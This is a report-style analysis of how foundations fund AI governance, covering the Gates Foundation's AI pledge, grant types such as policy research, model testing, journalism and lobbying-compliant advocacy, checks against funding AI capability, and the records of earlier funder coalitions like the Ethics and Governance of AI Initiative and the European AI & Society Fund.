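In 2025, most of the leaders told CEP that their board discussed AI only occasionally or never. The Technology Association of Grantmakers (TAG) found that 30% of foundations had an AI policy and 9% had both a policy and an advisory committee, but such policies often deal with staff use. *Results of the TAG 2024 State of Philanthropy Tech Survey* (Bilodeau, 2024) describes TAG as an association of technology staff at foundations, so its respondents may be keener on AI than their colleagues. The questionnaire for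 TAG's *2026 State of Philanthropy Tech Survey* (2026) mainly covers technology investment, systems, data and AI, and security. The results should give a better picture of foundations' internal use of technology, but probably not of their governance grants.

### The Gates Foundation's AI commitments

In September 2026 the Gates Foundation pledged $1 billion over two years for AI projects. *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality as foundation pledges $1B* (Pollard, 2026) reports that about $400 million will go to education, $400 million to healthcare, $100 million to farming and $100 million to data in neglected languages. The money will support tools including one that checks clinicians' reports for overlooked symptoms and an app that advises farmers on weather and pests. *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the foundation's chief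 executive, Mark Suzman, expects the total to grow.

The pledge is 5% to 6% of the $9 billion a year that the Gates Foundation (2026) plans to spend. AI matters more to the strategy than that share suggests, because Bill Gates has promised that "all of our work" will take full advantage of it. The foundation also helps fund NextLadder Ventures, a $1 billion, 15-year effort to support tools for low-income Americans. Anthropic is giving NextLadder expert help and credits for Claude, according to TechRadar's *A new Bill Gates charity foundation is spending $1bn*.

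Little of the September pledge can be for governance, since the four rounded amounts already add up to the full $1 billion. Pollard writes that the foundation focuses more on spreading AI's benefits than on safeguards. Gates says in the Goalkeepers report that the risks to jobs, security and institutions are real, but he discusses them in a separate essay. The foundation's AI principles, which include privacy, transparency and proceeding responsibly, guide the projects it funds but don't limit what AI companies do elsewhere.

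A week after the pledge, the foundation launched a coalition to improve AI in underrepresented languages. Associated Press' *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* (2026) reports that the coalition has 60 partners, including Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation. They aim to reach more than three billion people within five years. The Goalkeepers report warns that when a pregnant Malawian woman says her water has broken, a model could think she has "thrown away water". Better data would help prevent such mistakes and also make the companies' products more useful in new markets.

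Suzman said the language work should go "full speed ahead" even though some large AI companies were urging slower development of advanced models. He thinks governments must regulate AI's effects on cybersecurity and on children's development. This division of labour is defensible, because the Gates Foundation knows much more about clinics than about AI law, and the people it serves may lose more from having no access to AI than from weak rules on it. But few charities work so closely with the leading AI companies, so the foundation may be passing up an unusual chance to press them for safeguards.

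Counting every foundation that calls AI central to its work as a supporter of governance would badly overestimate how much governance work gets funded. The count would include the Gates pledge, which is worth five times as much per year as the Humanity AI coalition's.

### Four objections

Some foundations fear that AI will draw them away from their missions. Climate change, interest rates and ageing populations also affect almost every charitable cause, and nobody expects a literacy foundation to have a plan for each. If its staff study AI, they have less time for reading lessons. One nonprofit leader told CEP that funders were making it harder to pay for staff by shifting the conversation to technology.

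Clara Bennett of the Omidyar Network says funders don't have to be technology funders to care how AI affects their issues. Her argument starts from a foundation's existing mission, so it is a good reason to consider whether AI is core to that work, but a weaker reason to redirect funding. Palfrey says that before entering a new field, MacArthur asks whether the problem is meaningful and whether philanthropy is well suited to help. A literacy foundation might decide that AI tutors matter a great deal to its work but that it has nothing useful to add on AI law.

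Lack of expertise is a more practical worry. A foundation that knows little about AI could back tools that don't work, or rely on advice from the companies selling them. In the CEP survey, 62% of foundations said few or none of their staff had a solid understanding of AI. BASTA, a nonprofit that helps first-generation college students find careers, had to persuade its funders to support an AI tool because some doubted their own ability to vet it.

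Advocates reply that foundations can learn. Eric Sears, who directs MacArthur's technology programme, advises them to start by listening to their existing grantees. The Kauffman and Ford foundations have set up AI fellowships. But 83% of nonprofits told CEP that none of their foundation funders had talked to them about AI, so in 2025 most of this learning had yet to begin. Hiring can also help only some foundations, because if hundreds of them looked for AI specialists, they would compete for the same scarce grantmakers whose time already limits Coefficient Giving. The objection is a convincing reason to share expertise but a much weaker reason to ignore AI.

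Some also suspect that foundations are following fashion. Sears himself thinks fear of missing out is driving a lot of AI adoption. A nonprofit leader in the CEP survey said AI harms the work if it only helps funders feel they are providing something new. If grantees aren't asking for help with AI, a funder that offers it may be doing so to look modern.

However, a low number of requests doesn't prove that demand is low. CEP found in 2018 that nonprofit leaders often ask for what they think funders want to give. When CEP asked them about AI directly in 2025, 68% wanted staff education and 63% wanted money for tools. Many might still have preferred unrestricted grants if CEP had offered that choice. The criticism that funders are following a fashion is also weaker for AI governance than for AI tools, because someone who thinks AI is overhyped can still want rules for it.

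Foundations can also become alarmed about AI because alarm is fashionable. Chantal Forster told the CEP researchers that, in some surveys, Black Americans use AI more than white Americans do and want less regulation of it. A funder that campaigns for strict rules on behalf of marginalised communities should find out whether those communities want such rules.

The hardest objection to answer is that other needs are urgent. *Gilded Giving 2026* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2026) cites CEP figures showing that 69% of US nonprofits had their funding cut in 2025. In 2026, 73% of nonprofit leaders reported more demand for their services, and 46% were concerned that their organisation would have to close or merge. When a shelter closes, it is obvious who suffers, while the benefits of an AI policy grant are uncertain and may take years to arrive. AI tools can't make up for the billions that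 governments have cut from global health either, Suzman told Bishop.

Foundations could respond by spending more in total. They hold $1.8 trillion in assets, according to *We're researchers tracking the nonprofit crisis. Philanthropy's response is not enough* (Smith Arrillaga, 2026). An extra 1% of that would be $18 billion a year, or 36 times the yearly value of the Gates pledge. But if a foundation keeps its budget fixed, every AI grant takes money from something else, and its board has to show that the AI grant is a better use of the money. That often won't be true for a local foundation whose grantees are about to close.

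### Three ways to organise the work

A separate programme gives AI its own staff and budget. Sears has worked on the social effects of AI at MacArthur for nearly a decade, long enough to know which organisations do good work. His programme also collaborates with MacArthur's other programmes, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Technology in the Public Interest*. Outsiders can see roughly what such a programme spends. But everyone else at the foundation may treat AI as the technology team's job, a habit that Forster and Iyer want to break.

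Asking every programme about AI avoids this and costs little. Porticus and the Laudes Foundation invited bids in November 2025 to analyse how AI affects their grantmaking. However, spending is harder to trace when spread across programmes. The Gates Foundation's annual report for 2025 has no separate line for innovation or research, on the grounds that innovation is "infused in everything we do". If a foundation reported its AI governance spending the same way, outsiders couldn't tell whether there was any.

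Spreading AI work across programmes also leaves nobody responsible for general rules. Better testing of frontier models might help a foundation's health, jobs and education programmes a little, but no single programme gains enough to pay for it, so each has a reason to leave it to the others. The same problem arises between foundations. Palfrey says that a foundation could spend everything it has in a year and still fall short on AI, which is why MacArthur does almost none of this work alone.

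A time-limited fund makes sense if early decisions will last, because it concentrates money in the years when governments are writing the first rules. Humanity AI, for example, has a five-year plan. If several foundations contribute, small ones can draw on staff they couldn't afford to hire themselves. But a fund may close while the rules are still changing. MacArthur has run several large programmes with fixed end dates, including one on nuclear risks that ended in 2023. It had been one of the biggest funders of nuclear policy work, and its departure left many groups in the field short of money.

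Large foundations can combine these approaches by asking every programme about AI every year or two and giving a specialist team a budget for general governance work. That would be excessive for most other foundations, since the median one in CEP's survey had nine staff and gave away about $12.5 million a year. A foundation that size could ask about AI at an annual board meeting and, if it wanted to support governance, contribute to a pooled fund instead of hiring an AI specialist.

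## What can grants buy, and how can they avoid paying for capability?

Foundations can pay for research, expert staff, model tests, lawsuits, reporting, organising and noncommercial AI, but officials, judges, voters and companies make the decisions that funders hope will follow. Some of the money also makes AI more capable. Funders can spot much of this in advance by looking closely at a proposal's budget and asking what would happen without the grant.

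### Policy research

With a research grant, a funder pays an analyst to publish a finding or proposal, an official reads it while drafting a rule, and the rule changes. Coefficient Giving's $68 million for Epoch AI over three years is a large example. Epoch AI estimates how much computing went into different models, and some AI rules depend on that amount. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

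Officials are usually the most likely point of failure, since they may read the research too late or never. Harris and Deb (2024), in *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, discuss the "pacing problem", in which technology changes faster than governments can regulate it. They propose that foundations quickly set up an international body to coordinate national AI rules, rather than wait years for governments to create one. For the proposal to work, foundations would have to fund the body and governments would have to take it seriously.

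US lobbying law leaves foundations a lot of room to fund policy advocacy. The IRS (2004) told a charity in a letter that lobbying means trying to influence a legislature, so efforts to shape regulations don't count. A foundation could therefore pay a think tank to argue for stricter testing standards at CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre.

### Experts in government

Fellowship programmes recruit technical specialists, train them in policy and place them in government offices, where their advice may change what those offices do. The Packard Foundation's *TechCongress Foundation* lists two grants of $450,000 to TechCongress, which places technologists in Congress. The second, made in 2026, is for general support over 40 months.

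The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs a larger programme. It pays fellows from $78,000 to more than $190,000 a year, according to an advertisement posted at Rutgers, and has placed them in the White House, federal departments and Senate committees. At those salaries, $450,000 would pay one fellow for roughly two to six years, excluding training and overheads. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, counts $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave $11.8 million of this. Another $14 million came through two charities that host donor-advised funds, so the filings may not show who chose those grants.

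Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* found that Horizon had placed every fellow so far, and that all who had finished were still in policy or public service. Founders Pledge thought it was too early to judge Horizon's effect on their careers. Some fellows would probably have gone into policy anyway, and a career in government doesn't show that any decision changed.

The least certain step is the fellow's influence over the office. Horizon said in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* that it takes no policy positions and that host organisations direct fellows' work. If that is right, a funder is buying expertise for the office and can't count on any particular policy. Critics suspect that funders are getting more than that. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025)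 cites Politico's 2023 report that Horizon had funded fellows working on AI in Senate Democratic offices. Politico described Horizon as "effectively created" by Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Funders of these programmes can't easily promise impartial help and also take credit for the laws that follow.

### Independent testing of models

A testing grant pays people outside an AI company to measure what its models can do and how they fail. If they find a problem, the company may fix it or delay a release, or a regulator may step in. Useful grants can be small. Founders Pledge, for example, gave $63,000 for the EvalEval Coalition's public dashboard of test results.

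However, testers usually have no power over the company, which can refuse them access, give them too little time or release the model regardless of what they find. Publishing the results helps, because customers, reporters and officials can then put pressure on the company. Limits on lobbying rarely matter here, since reporting a test result doesn't involve taking a position on a bill.

Lucy Bernholz, who directs Stanford's Digital Civil Society Lab, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that foundations should put safety testing ahead of AI adoption. She thought funders were pressing nonprofits to value efficiency over their missions.

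### Lawsuits

Unlike a report, a successful lawsuit can force a company to act. The funder pays lawyers to bring a case or petition an official, and a court or an attorney general makes an order. The Omidyar Network has supported antitrust suits against Google. It also helped petition California's attorney general to examine OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company. The Chronicle gives no amounts for either effort.

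Courts can only apply existing law, so the hardest part is often finding a law that the company has broken and a plaintiff with the right to sue. Cases can also take years, and AI companies can afford to litigate for longer than most charities can. Lobbying limits don't restrict this work, because courts and attorneys general aren't legislatures.

Groups that challenge AI companies may also need money for legal defence. In 2025 NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against several nonprofits that had criticised it.

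### Journalism

Reporting grants pay journalists to find out what companies or officials are doing. Readers, investors or legislators then react, and someone changes their behaviour. In October 2026 the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that had mainly placed early-career reporters in newsrooms, announced a programme that funds whole teams and series. The programme aims to distribute at least $10 million by the end of 2027, according to Roush (2026), in *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*.

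The US public radio network NPR received $250,000 for its Power and Influence team. "Machine Gods", a twice-weekly show by the technology journalists Casey Newton and Kevin Roose in partnership with NPR, received $480,000. Tarbell's priorities include scrutiny of frontier AI companies, lobbying and campaign money, AI policy, incidents, developments in China and effects on jobs. The newsrooms make all editorial decisions.

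Outside money can weaken readers' trust in journalism. A Tarbell fellow wrote NBC's story about the legal threats. OpenAI complained privately to NBC that one of Tarbell's donors, the Future of Life Institute, appeared in the story, and NBC later added a disclosure. Tarbell replied that it keeps a strict firewall between its funding and its fellows' work. Tani reports that some fellows' stories have been positive about AI, or critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic. He still advises editors to think twice before accepting reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view.

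Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* traces about $26 million in gifts to Tarbell since 2022. The Future of Life Institute, the donor OpenAI objected to, gave $150,000, or 0.6%, while Coefficient Giving gave 89%. Coefficient says it has no involvement in coverage decisions. But its main donor, Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic, so readers of a story comparing OpenAI with Anthropic would have good reason to want to know about Coefficient's money.

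It's also unclear how much AI journalism would exist without these grants. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in a review that Manifund reproduces, doubted that the field needed much more investment, because technology reporting was already growing every day, but he thought Tarbell could use more money well. Grants are probably easiest to justify for slow investigations, which cost a lot and may not attract many readers, whereas a talk show by well-known journalists is more likely to find advertisers.

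### Organising, and the limits on lobbying

Organising grants pay people to bring workers or residents together to put pressure on an employer or a legislature. The Model Alliance's campaign for New York's law on digital replicas worked this way. Foundations' grants of at least $1.9 million to the Algorithmic Justice League are another example. These groups need leverage, and workers who are easy to replace have little. The groups also have to keep their members active for years, often longer than a grant lasts.

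Lobbying limits matter most for this kind of work, because organisers usually want a particular law. A private foundation can't make a grant on the understanding, written or oral, that the recipient will use it for lobbying. But it can support a public charity that lobbies, in either of two ways:

- It can give general support, which the charity may spend as it likes. The IRS's *General support grants to public charities* gives the example of a charity that tells a foundation it lobbies on mental health law. The grant is lawful even if the charity later spends it on that lobbying.
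- It can fund a specific project that includes some lobbying. Under the IRS's *Specific project grants*, the foundation's grants to the project in a year can't exceed the part of that year's project budget that isn't for lobbying.

New campaigns often have no legal status of their own and operate inside an established charity. Alliance for Justice's *Project Grant Rule* (2023) explains that foundations can't give general support to such a campaign, so they have to use a project grant.

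The charity also has its own limit. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* sets out a sliding scale that most public charities can choose to follow. A charity that spends $2 million a year may spend up to $250,000 of that on lobbying, which is $225,000 plus 5% of its spending above $1.5 million. The limit peaks at $1 million once a charity spends $17 million a year. Charities that exceed their limit pay a 25% tax on the excess and can lose their tax exemption if they lobby too much over four years. US tax law treats ballot measures as legislation, so a charity's spending on measures like the 2026 votes on data centres counts towards its limit.

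Some foundations forbid grantees to spend any of their grant on lobbying. Alliance for Justice's *Grants and Lobbying* (2024) calls such a ban "unnecessarily restrictive" for grants to public charities. If every funder of the $2 million charity imposed one, the charity would have no money for lobbying, although the law would allow it to spend $250,000. A foundation must impose a ban when the recipient is a 501(c)(4) advocacy organisation or any other organisation that is not a public charity.

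### Public alternatives to commercial AI

Some grants pay for models, datasets and software that don't belong to a company. Researchers and public agencies can then study AI without a company's permission, or use it without becoming a customer. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen gave $125 million to Ai2, the nonprofit research institute he founded in 2014. Ai2 has released open alternatives to commercial chatbots, and one of its tools detects illegal fishing.

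The case for funding public models is weakest on cost. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million to train GPT-3 in 2020 and, within a few years, more than $100 million on a later model. Few people will choose a public model that is much worse than a commercial one. Ai2 increasingly focuses on work that companies neglect, such as safety and tools for poorer countries. EleutherAI has stopped trying to build the largest open models. Charities can probably do more by maintaining research tools than by competing with frontier models.

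### How charitable money supports capability

Foundations considering a grant to EleutherAI have asked its head, Stella Biderman, "How do we know you won't pull an OpenAI?" They fear that a charity will use their gifts to build something valuable and then turn commercial. Biderman can cite her refusal of an offer from a prominent venture capitalist, who promised to raise $100 million, more than 30 times EleutherAI's annual budget, if it gave up its charitable status. The volunteers who founded EleutherAI were also angry at OpenAI for withholding GPT-3's source code, and built an open alternative.

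One refusal doesn't bind future leaders, though. OpenAI sought investors because its computing costs outgrew its donations, and any charity that tries to keep up with the most advanced AI developers will face the same pressure. EleutherAI's choice to stay small is therefore probably a better safeguard than its leaders' intentions. Even so, companies have hired away some of its staff, so they benefit from skills that grants helped develop.

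Safety research can also improve commercial products. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped develop the method, and OpenAI later used it to make ChatGPT more helpful. Companies would probably have found something similar before long because it made their products easier to sell, which suggests that a charity would have had little reason to pay for it.

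Many grantees spend part of their grants on AI companies' services, but this does little to finance frontier research. If a nonprofit spent an entire $1 million grant on Claude, Anthropic's revenue for a quarter would rise by about 0.006%. A bigger problem is that staff learn one company's product and build their work around it, which makes it hard to switch.

Free credits can create the same dependence. The credits and $10,000 grants that Anthropic has promised to nonprofits are part of Claude Corps, a $150 million programme it announced in June 2026. Gamboa (2026), in *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits*, reports that the programme will also place 1,000 fellows, trained to use Claude, at nonprofits for a year. For 400 hosts, the cash grants come to $4 million, less than 3% of the total. A year of free skilled help could be worth far more to a small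 charity than the cash, but when the year ends, the charity may have systems that depend on Claude and nobody whose job is to compare alternatives. Bella DeVaan of the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive research group, objected that AI companies can't define their own duties to the public.

OpenAI has a similar programme for newsrooms. In September 2026 it promised another $10 million for AI fellowships at the Lenfest Institute, which supports local journalism. *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that half of the $10 million is credits for OpenAI's products.

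In *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, Tofel (2026) estimates that OpenAI has given US newsrooms $25 million in cash in the last few years, two and a half times what Tarbell plans to distribute. Tofel, who used to run the business side of the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica and sometimes consults for Lenfest, thinks OpenAI almost certainly sees the money as marketing. He expects it to stop eventually, as Facebook's funding for news did. He doesn't tell newsrooms to refuse the money, but he wants them to disclose it to readers and put as much effort into holding AI companies to account.

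Werdmuller (2026), a former participant, describes a better experience in *The Lenfest AI Collaborative has additional funding*. He writes that ProPublica never felt pressure to abandon its very careful approach to AI while he was its senior director of technology. He hired two fellows through the programme and learned a lot from other newsrooms. But ProPublica is large and well known, and a struggling local paper might find it harder to criticise a company that pays for its staff.

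Openly released models can help companies and criminals as well as researchers. Harris and Deb name EleutherAI, Meta and Mistral among the developers whose models are easy to misuse. Once someone has downloaded a model, its developer can't monitor its use or make them install a fix. Deb works for the Omidyar Network, which funds EleutherAI, so even people within one foundation may disagree about whether open models are a public good.

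### Checks that a funder can apply

Four questions cover most of these routes:

- Who owns the result? The grant agreement can let the grantee publish without a company's approval and keep data and software in charitable hands. But companies can read published research too. If a method would mainly improve products, open publication doesn't solve the problem.
- Who would have paid anyway? Companies will usually pay for work that makes their models more reliable, so a grant for it may just save them money. They are much less likely to pay for findings that could embarrass them.
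- What happens if the grantee converts? The agreement can require the grantee to return unspent money and to transfer whatever the grant paid for to another charity. A small donor can't usually impose terms on the whole organisation.
- Where does the computing budget go? The proposal should separate computing for tests of existing models from computing for training new ones, and it should list any free credits.

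Suppose a nonprofit asks a private foundation for $1 million to spend a year testing AI agents on claims for unemployment benefits. AI agents are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision.

| Part of the budget | Amount | Result of the checks | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries for testers and engineers | $550,000 | Companies are unlikely to pay for tests they don't control | Fund, with a right to publish |
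| Access to commercial agents | $120,000 | AI companies receive the money, but the tests need their products | Fund at normal prices, without free credits |
| Computing to train an agent that makes fewer mistakes | $180,000 | Companies would pay for this, since it could improve their products | Decline |
| Reports and briefings for officials | $150,000 | Little effect on capability | Fund |

The foundation could reduce the grant to $820,000, or keep it at $1 million and let the nonprofit use the other $180,000 to repeat its tests when companies update their agents. With the smaller grant, the share that goes to AI and cloud companies falls from 30% to about 15%. The agreement could also require the nonprofit to give its test cases and software to another charity if it becomes a company, but the agreement can't stop the engineers from taking jobs at Anthropic or OpenAI.

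Now suppose the nonprofit also wants to lobby for a state bill that would make such tests compulsory, and other donors add $200,000 to its original $1 million budget. If it plans to spend $200,000 on lobbying, the foundation could legally pay for the remaining $1 million of other work. If it plans to spend $250,000 on lobbying, the foundation can give at most $950,000. According to the IRS letter, if the nonprofit then lobbies more than it budgeted, the foundation owes no tax for that year, provided it had no reason to doubt the budget. It might have reason to doubt the following year's budget.

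### When oversight needs capability work

Refusing to fund any capability work would make some oversight worse. Biderman argues that society needs experts who know how to develop AI but have no financial interest in its success, and people learn much of that skill by building models. Researchers also need models with public training data to trace a model's behaviour back to the data it learned from. Testers who can't get the best performance out of a model may underestimate what it could do in more skilled hands. They often have to build software that helps the model plan, search the web or run code, and a company could sell much the same software as a product.

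These arguments are stronger for small models and known techniques than for new ways to make AI more capable. Funders should worry more about new methods than about large computing bills. Anthropic's research budget runs to billions of dollars, so $1 million of extra computing at a charity will barely affect the frontier. But a good training idea may cost very little to discover, and every company can use it once someone publishes it.

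This could change the decision on the $180,000 in the example. The testers might show that existing agents make so many simple mistakes that nobody can tell how a better one would treat difficult claims. Training a more reliable agent would then be part of the test. The foundation could pay for the training and ask the nonprofit to publish the results but not the training method, although this would make the work harder for other researchers to check.

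## What did earlier foundation coalitions on AI do?

Four large coalitions preceded Humanity AI, but only two have a clear record of where their money went. The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative awarded about $23 million between 2017 and 2022, mostly to universities. The European AI & Society Fund has awarded €13.6 million to civil society groups since 2020. Ten US foundations announced $200 million in 2023, and $400 million was announced for Current AI in 2025, but these larger sums are much harder to match with particular grants.

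### How joint funding works

Suppose ten foundations each want to spend $1 million on AI governance. In a pooled fund, they combine the $10 million and a committee decides on the grants. Under aligned giving, each foundation keeps its $1 million, picks its own grantees and counts the grants towards a shared total of $10 million. The foundations could also give the money to an intermediary, an organisation whose staff and board choose the grantees. In practice these arrangements overlap, because most pooled funds need staff to find and check applicants.

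A pooled fund is often not a legal entity, so an established charity holds the money. The Network of European Foundations hosts several pooled funds, including the European AI & Society Fund. Each of that fund's partners has a seat on its Steering Committee, which helps set strategy, and a small team runs the fund day to day.

Staff are probably the main running cost. The European fund had a team of five in 2025 and has a budget of €3.5 million for 2026. That is about €700,000 per staff member, while a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving might direct $30 million or more in a year. The comparison is a little unfair because the European team also raises money, trains grantees and briefs funders. But any fund that makes many small grants will spend a larger share of its money on staff than one that makes a few big ones. Aligned giving takes little more than time in meetings, but members have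 no shared staff to read applications.

Many foundations join a pooled fund to learn. Eli Sugarman of the Hewlett Foundation told the European AI & Society Fund that membership had helped Hewlett understand global trends in AI and decide how Europe fits into its grantmaking. Joint funding also lets a foundation back a lawsuit or an untested group without paying the whole cost or facing all the criticism. Officials may also listen more closely to a group of foundations than to a single one.

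The main reason to stay out is lack of control, since a foundation with one seat among 18 can't insist on its favourite grantee. It also gets little public credit for the results. Some funds set a minimum contribution too. Civitates, a European democracy fund with the same host, asks for at least €100,000 a year, according to the Network of European Foundations' *NEF State of Play* (2026). That is about 1% of what the median foundation in the Center for Effective Philanthropy's survey gives away, but it could be most of a small foundation's technology budget. Contributions below the minimum make up 18% of Civitates' budget, although under its rules they shouldn't exceed 5%.

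Pooling can also be bad for grantees, because it gives them one chance at funding where ten separate foundations would have given them ten. This matters less if members keep making their own grants, as Hewlett does.

### The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative

In January 2017, a group of donors announced a $27 million fund to study AI's effects on society. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and the Omidyar Network promised $10 million each and the Knight Foundation $5 million, according to GeekWire. The Hewlett Foundation and the investor James Pallotta promised $1 million each. Later accounts, including The Chronicle of Philanthropy's, give a total of $26 million and leave out Pallotta, so he may never have given the money.

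The Miami Foundation, a community charity in Florida, held the money. The Knight Foundation's *AI Fund FAQ* explains that the Miami Foundation already managed funds for Knight and other organisations, and could handle the administration while others concentrated on research. The MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center ran the Initiative jointly. A steering committee of 18 people, six of them with votes, began advising on grants in October 2017, and a director, Tim Hwang, oversaw the grants.

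Etulain, Barry and Horváth (2022), in *Ethics and governance of AI evaluation report*, count 39 grantees and describe three routes to a grant:

- The two university centres received five annual grants, worth $14.5 million in total.
- Organisations that the director or the two centres already knew about received 29 awards, worth $8.1 million.
- Winners of an open competition on AI and the news received seven awards, worth $750,000.

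The two centres therefore received 62% of the money, and outsiders could compete openly for only about 3% of it. MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M* reports that $5.9 million of the first round went to the two centres. Their leaders were also among the fund's principals, alongside the donors. The arrangement was not secret, and it let the Initiative start quickly. But the centres also helped to find the fund's other grantees, which is a poor way to discover unfamiliar organisations. Only six of the 39 grantees were outside the United States.

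Universities received 80% of the money overall. Think tanks and advocacy groups got about 5% each. The advocacy groups included the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online, and the American Civil Liberties Union, which worked on face surveillance in Massachusetts. Other grants helped pay for a major academic conference on fairness in machine learning and for DigiChina, which studies Chinese technology policy. The Berkman Klein Center ran a forum that taught officials from 36 attorney general offices about privacy, cybersecurity and AI.

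The Markup, a newsroom that investigates technology companies, used its grant as seed money and had raised $25 million by the time the grant ended. The Initiative can't take much credit for that total. Its grants to the three media outlets it supported totaled less than $1 million, about 4% of its spending, so other donors must have supplied nearly all of The Markup's money. An early grant may have helped attract them, but a promising newsroom might have found another first donor.

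The Initiative is the only one of the four coalitions known to have paid for an outside evaluation. The Miami Foundation hired Caribou Digital, a research and advisory firm, in August 2021. The evaluators read more than 200 documents, surveyed grantees and carried out 30 interviews. They had to reconstruct the Initiative's theory of change because its leaders had never written one down. The evaluation is a good record of what the Initiative produced, but it is weak evidence of what the grants caused, because much of its information came from people who had received the money and it had no comparison group of similar organisations without grants.

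The grantees produced over 250 publications. In a random sample of 45 academic papers, a third had at least 100 citations and 31% had five or fewer. That's respectable for a new field, though citations show only that other researchers noticed the work. Etulain and colleagues also identified 21 AI tools that grantees had built or improved. A few were popular, including software from MuckRock that helps newsrooms sort large collections of documents. For most of the others, the evaluators found little evidence of continued use. Most of the training programmes seem to have stopped too.

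Seven grantees, which received $1.4 million in total, reported only outputs. In advice published after the Initiative had ended, the evaluators recommended that future coalitions plan, before making any grants, how they will measure results, and that they consider capping grants to any one type of organisation.

The Initiative raised $26 million and awarded about $23.3 million. If it spent all the rest on administration, staff and the evaluation, these costs were about 10% of the total. This seems reasonable for five years' work, but the two centres presumably had their own administrative costs, which their grants may have covered.

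### The European AI & Society Fund

Seven foundations started the fund in 2020, when the European Union was preparing its AI Act. According to idw, a German science news service, they were the Mott, King Baudouin, Oak, Mozilla and Open Society foundations, Luminate (another Omidyar organisation) and Stiftung Mercator. All seven were still members in March 2026, and another 11 had joined, including Ford, MacArthur and Hewlett. By the fund's own count, it has had 20 supporters, so only two seem to have left. The founders have stayed for more than five years, so they probably don't think the fund is wasting their money.

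The fund's first open call gave €1.55 million to 16 groups, according to the King Baudouin Foundation. Some already worked on technology, including European Digital Rights (a network of campaigners) and Panoptykon (a Polish group that monitors surveillance). Others represented patients, undocumented migrants and sex workers. The founders wanted the people AI would affect to join a debate that specialists had dominated. They moved quickly, and the call closed before the fund's first director started work in February 2021.

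Grants are usually small. A typical renewal is about €120,000 over two years, which is what the Brussels office of the Center for Democracy & Technology received in January 2026, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *Grantee Database*. That might pay for one member of staff, which can matter a lot to a group that has none working on AI. The European Disability Forum used to depend on digital rights groups for advice. Its director says in the Fund's *About Us* that the money now pays for a full-time AI policy officer.

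The fund has supported other kinds of work as well:

- It paid 14 fellows to investigate how large technology companies control AI markets.
- It helped Civio, a Spanish newsroom, take a case about transparency in government algorithms to Spain's Supreme Court.
- It set up a €10,000 fund for urgent joint work, which helped groups respond to facial recognition and similar surveillance at Pride marches in Hungary.
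- It offered grants of €5,000 for training and staff wellbeing, and 29 grantees asked for one in 2025.

The European AI & Society Fund's *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* reports that the fund received 325 proposals for a programme on holding companies and governments responsible for AI's harms. It made 15 grants, worth €2 million in total. Nearly three-quarters of the applicants were social justice organisations whose main work isn't technology. Many of the rejected proposals may have been weak, but the number of applicants suggests that this kind of work in Europe isn't limited by a lack of interested groups.

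The European AI & Society Fund made €3.5 million in new grants in 2024, according to its report *Our impact in 2024*, and €2.4 million in 2025. It raised €10 million in the 18 months from mid-2024, including €1 million from the Dutch postcode lottery. Some of this money will pay for grants in later years, so the amounts raised and granted in a given year may differ.

The Network of European Foundations reports that the fund has distributed over €13.6 million since 2020 but that its partners have contributed only "over €10.5 million". These can't both be complete totals unless the fund has another large source of income. The two amounts were probably mixed up, because an older version of the fund's website gave €10.5 million as the amount awarded. The €13.6 million figure appears in several newer sources and is probably right.

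There is less evidence about the European AI & Society Fund's results than about those of the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative. The fund's *Impact report* summarises what grantees told it in April 2023. They reported large gains in their policy, technical and communications skills, and credited their joint work with changes to the draft AI Act. They also said they struggled to keep up with so many new EU laws while facing well-funded industry lobbyists. Grantees have an incentive to describe their work favourably to a funder that will decide whether to renew their grants. The fund doesn't seem to have published an outside evaluation, though one would be worth paying for after five years and more than €13 million.

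In 2026 the fund began a five-year strategy that gives it a more active role in setting the field's priorities. It spent €1.8 million renewing grants to 14 organisations until the end of 2027. Grantees had complained that the way the industry talks about AI was a major obstacle, and in August the fund invited proposals for a €2 million programme called Building Narrative Power, according to DevelopmentAid's *New €2m Building Narrative Power funding and learning programme* (2026). The fund's community also has to defend existing rules, because the European Commission has proposed weakening some of them.

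### The $200 million pledge of 2023

On 1 November 2023, US Vice President Kamala Harris announced that ten foundations would support AI in the public interest. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *10 Foundations Pool $200 Million for Efforts to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2023) names them as the Packard, Ford, Heising-Simons, MacArthur, Kapor, Mozilla and Open Society foundations, the Democracy Fund, the Omidyar Network and the Wallace Global Fund. The foundations adopted five priorities from Harris's framework: democracy and rights, innovation for public benefit, workers, the accountability of AI companies, and international rules.

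This was aligned giving in which each foundation would keep control of its own money, despite what the Chronicle's headline suggested. The Ford Foundation's *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest* describes foundations "leveraging and aligning grantmaking", with a meeting in the new year to review progress.

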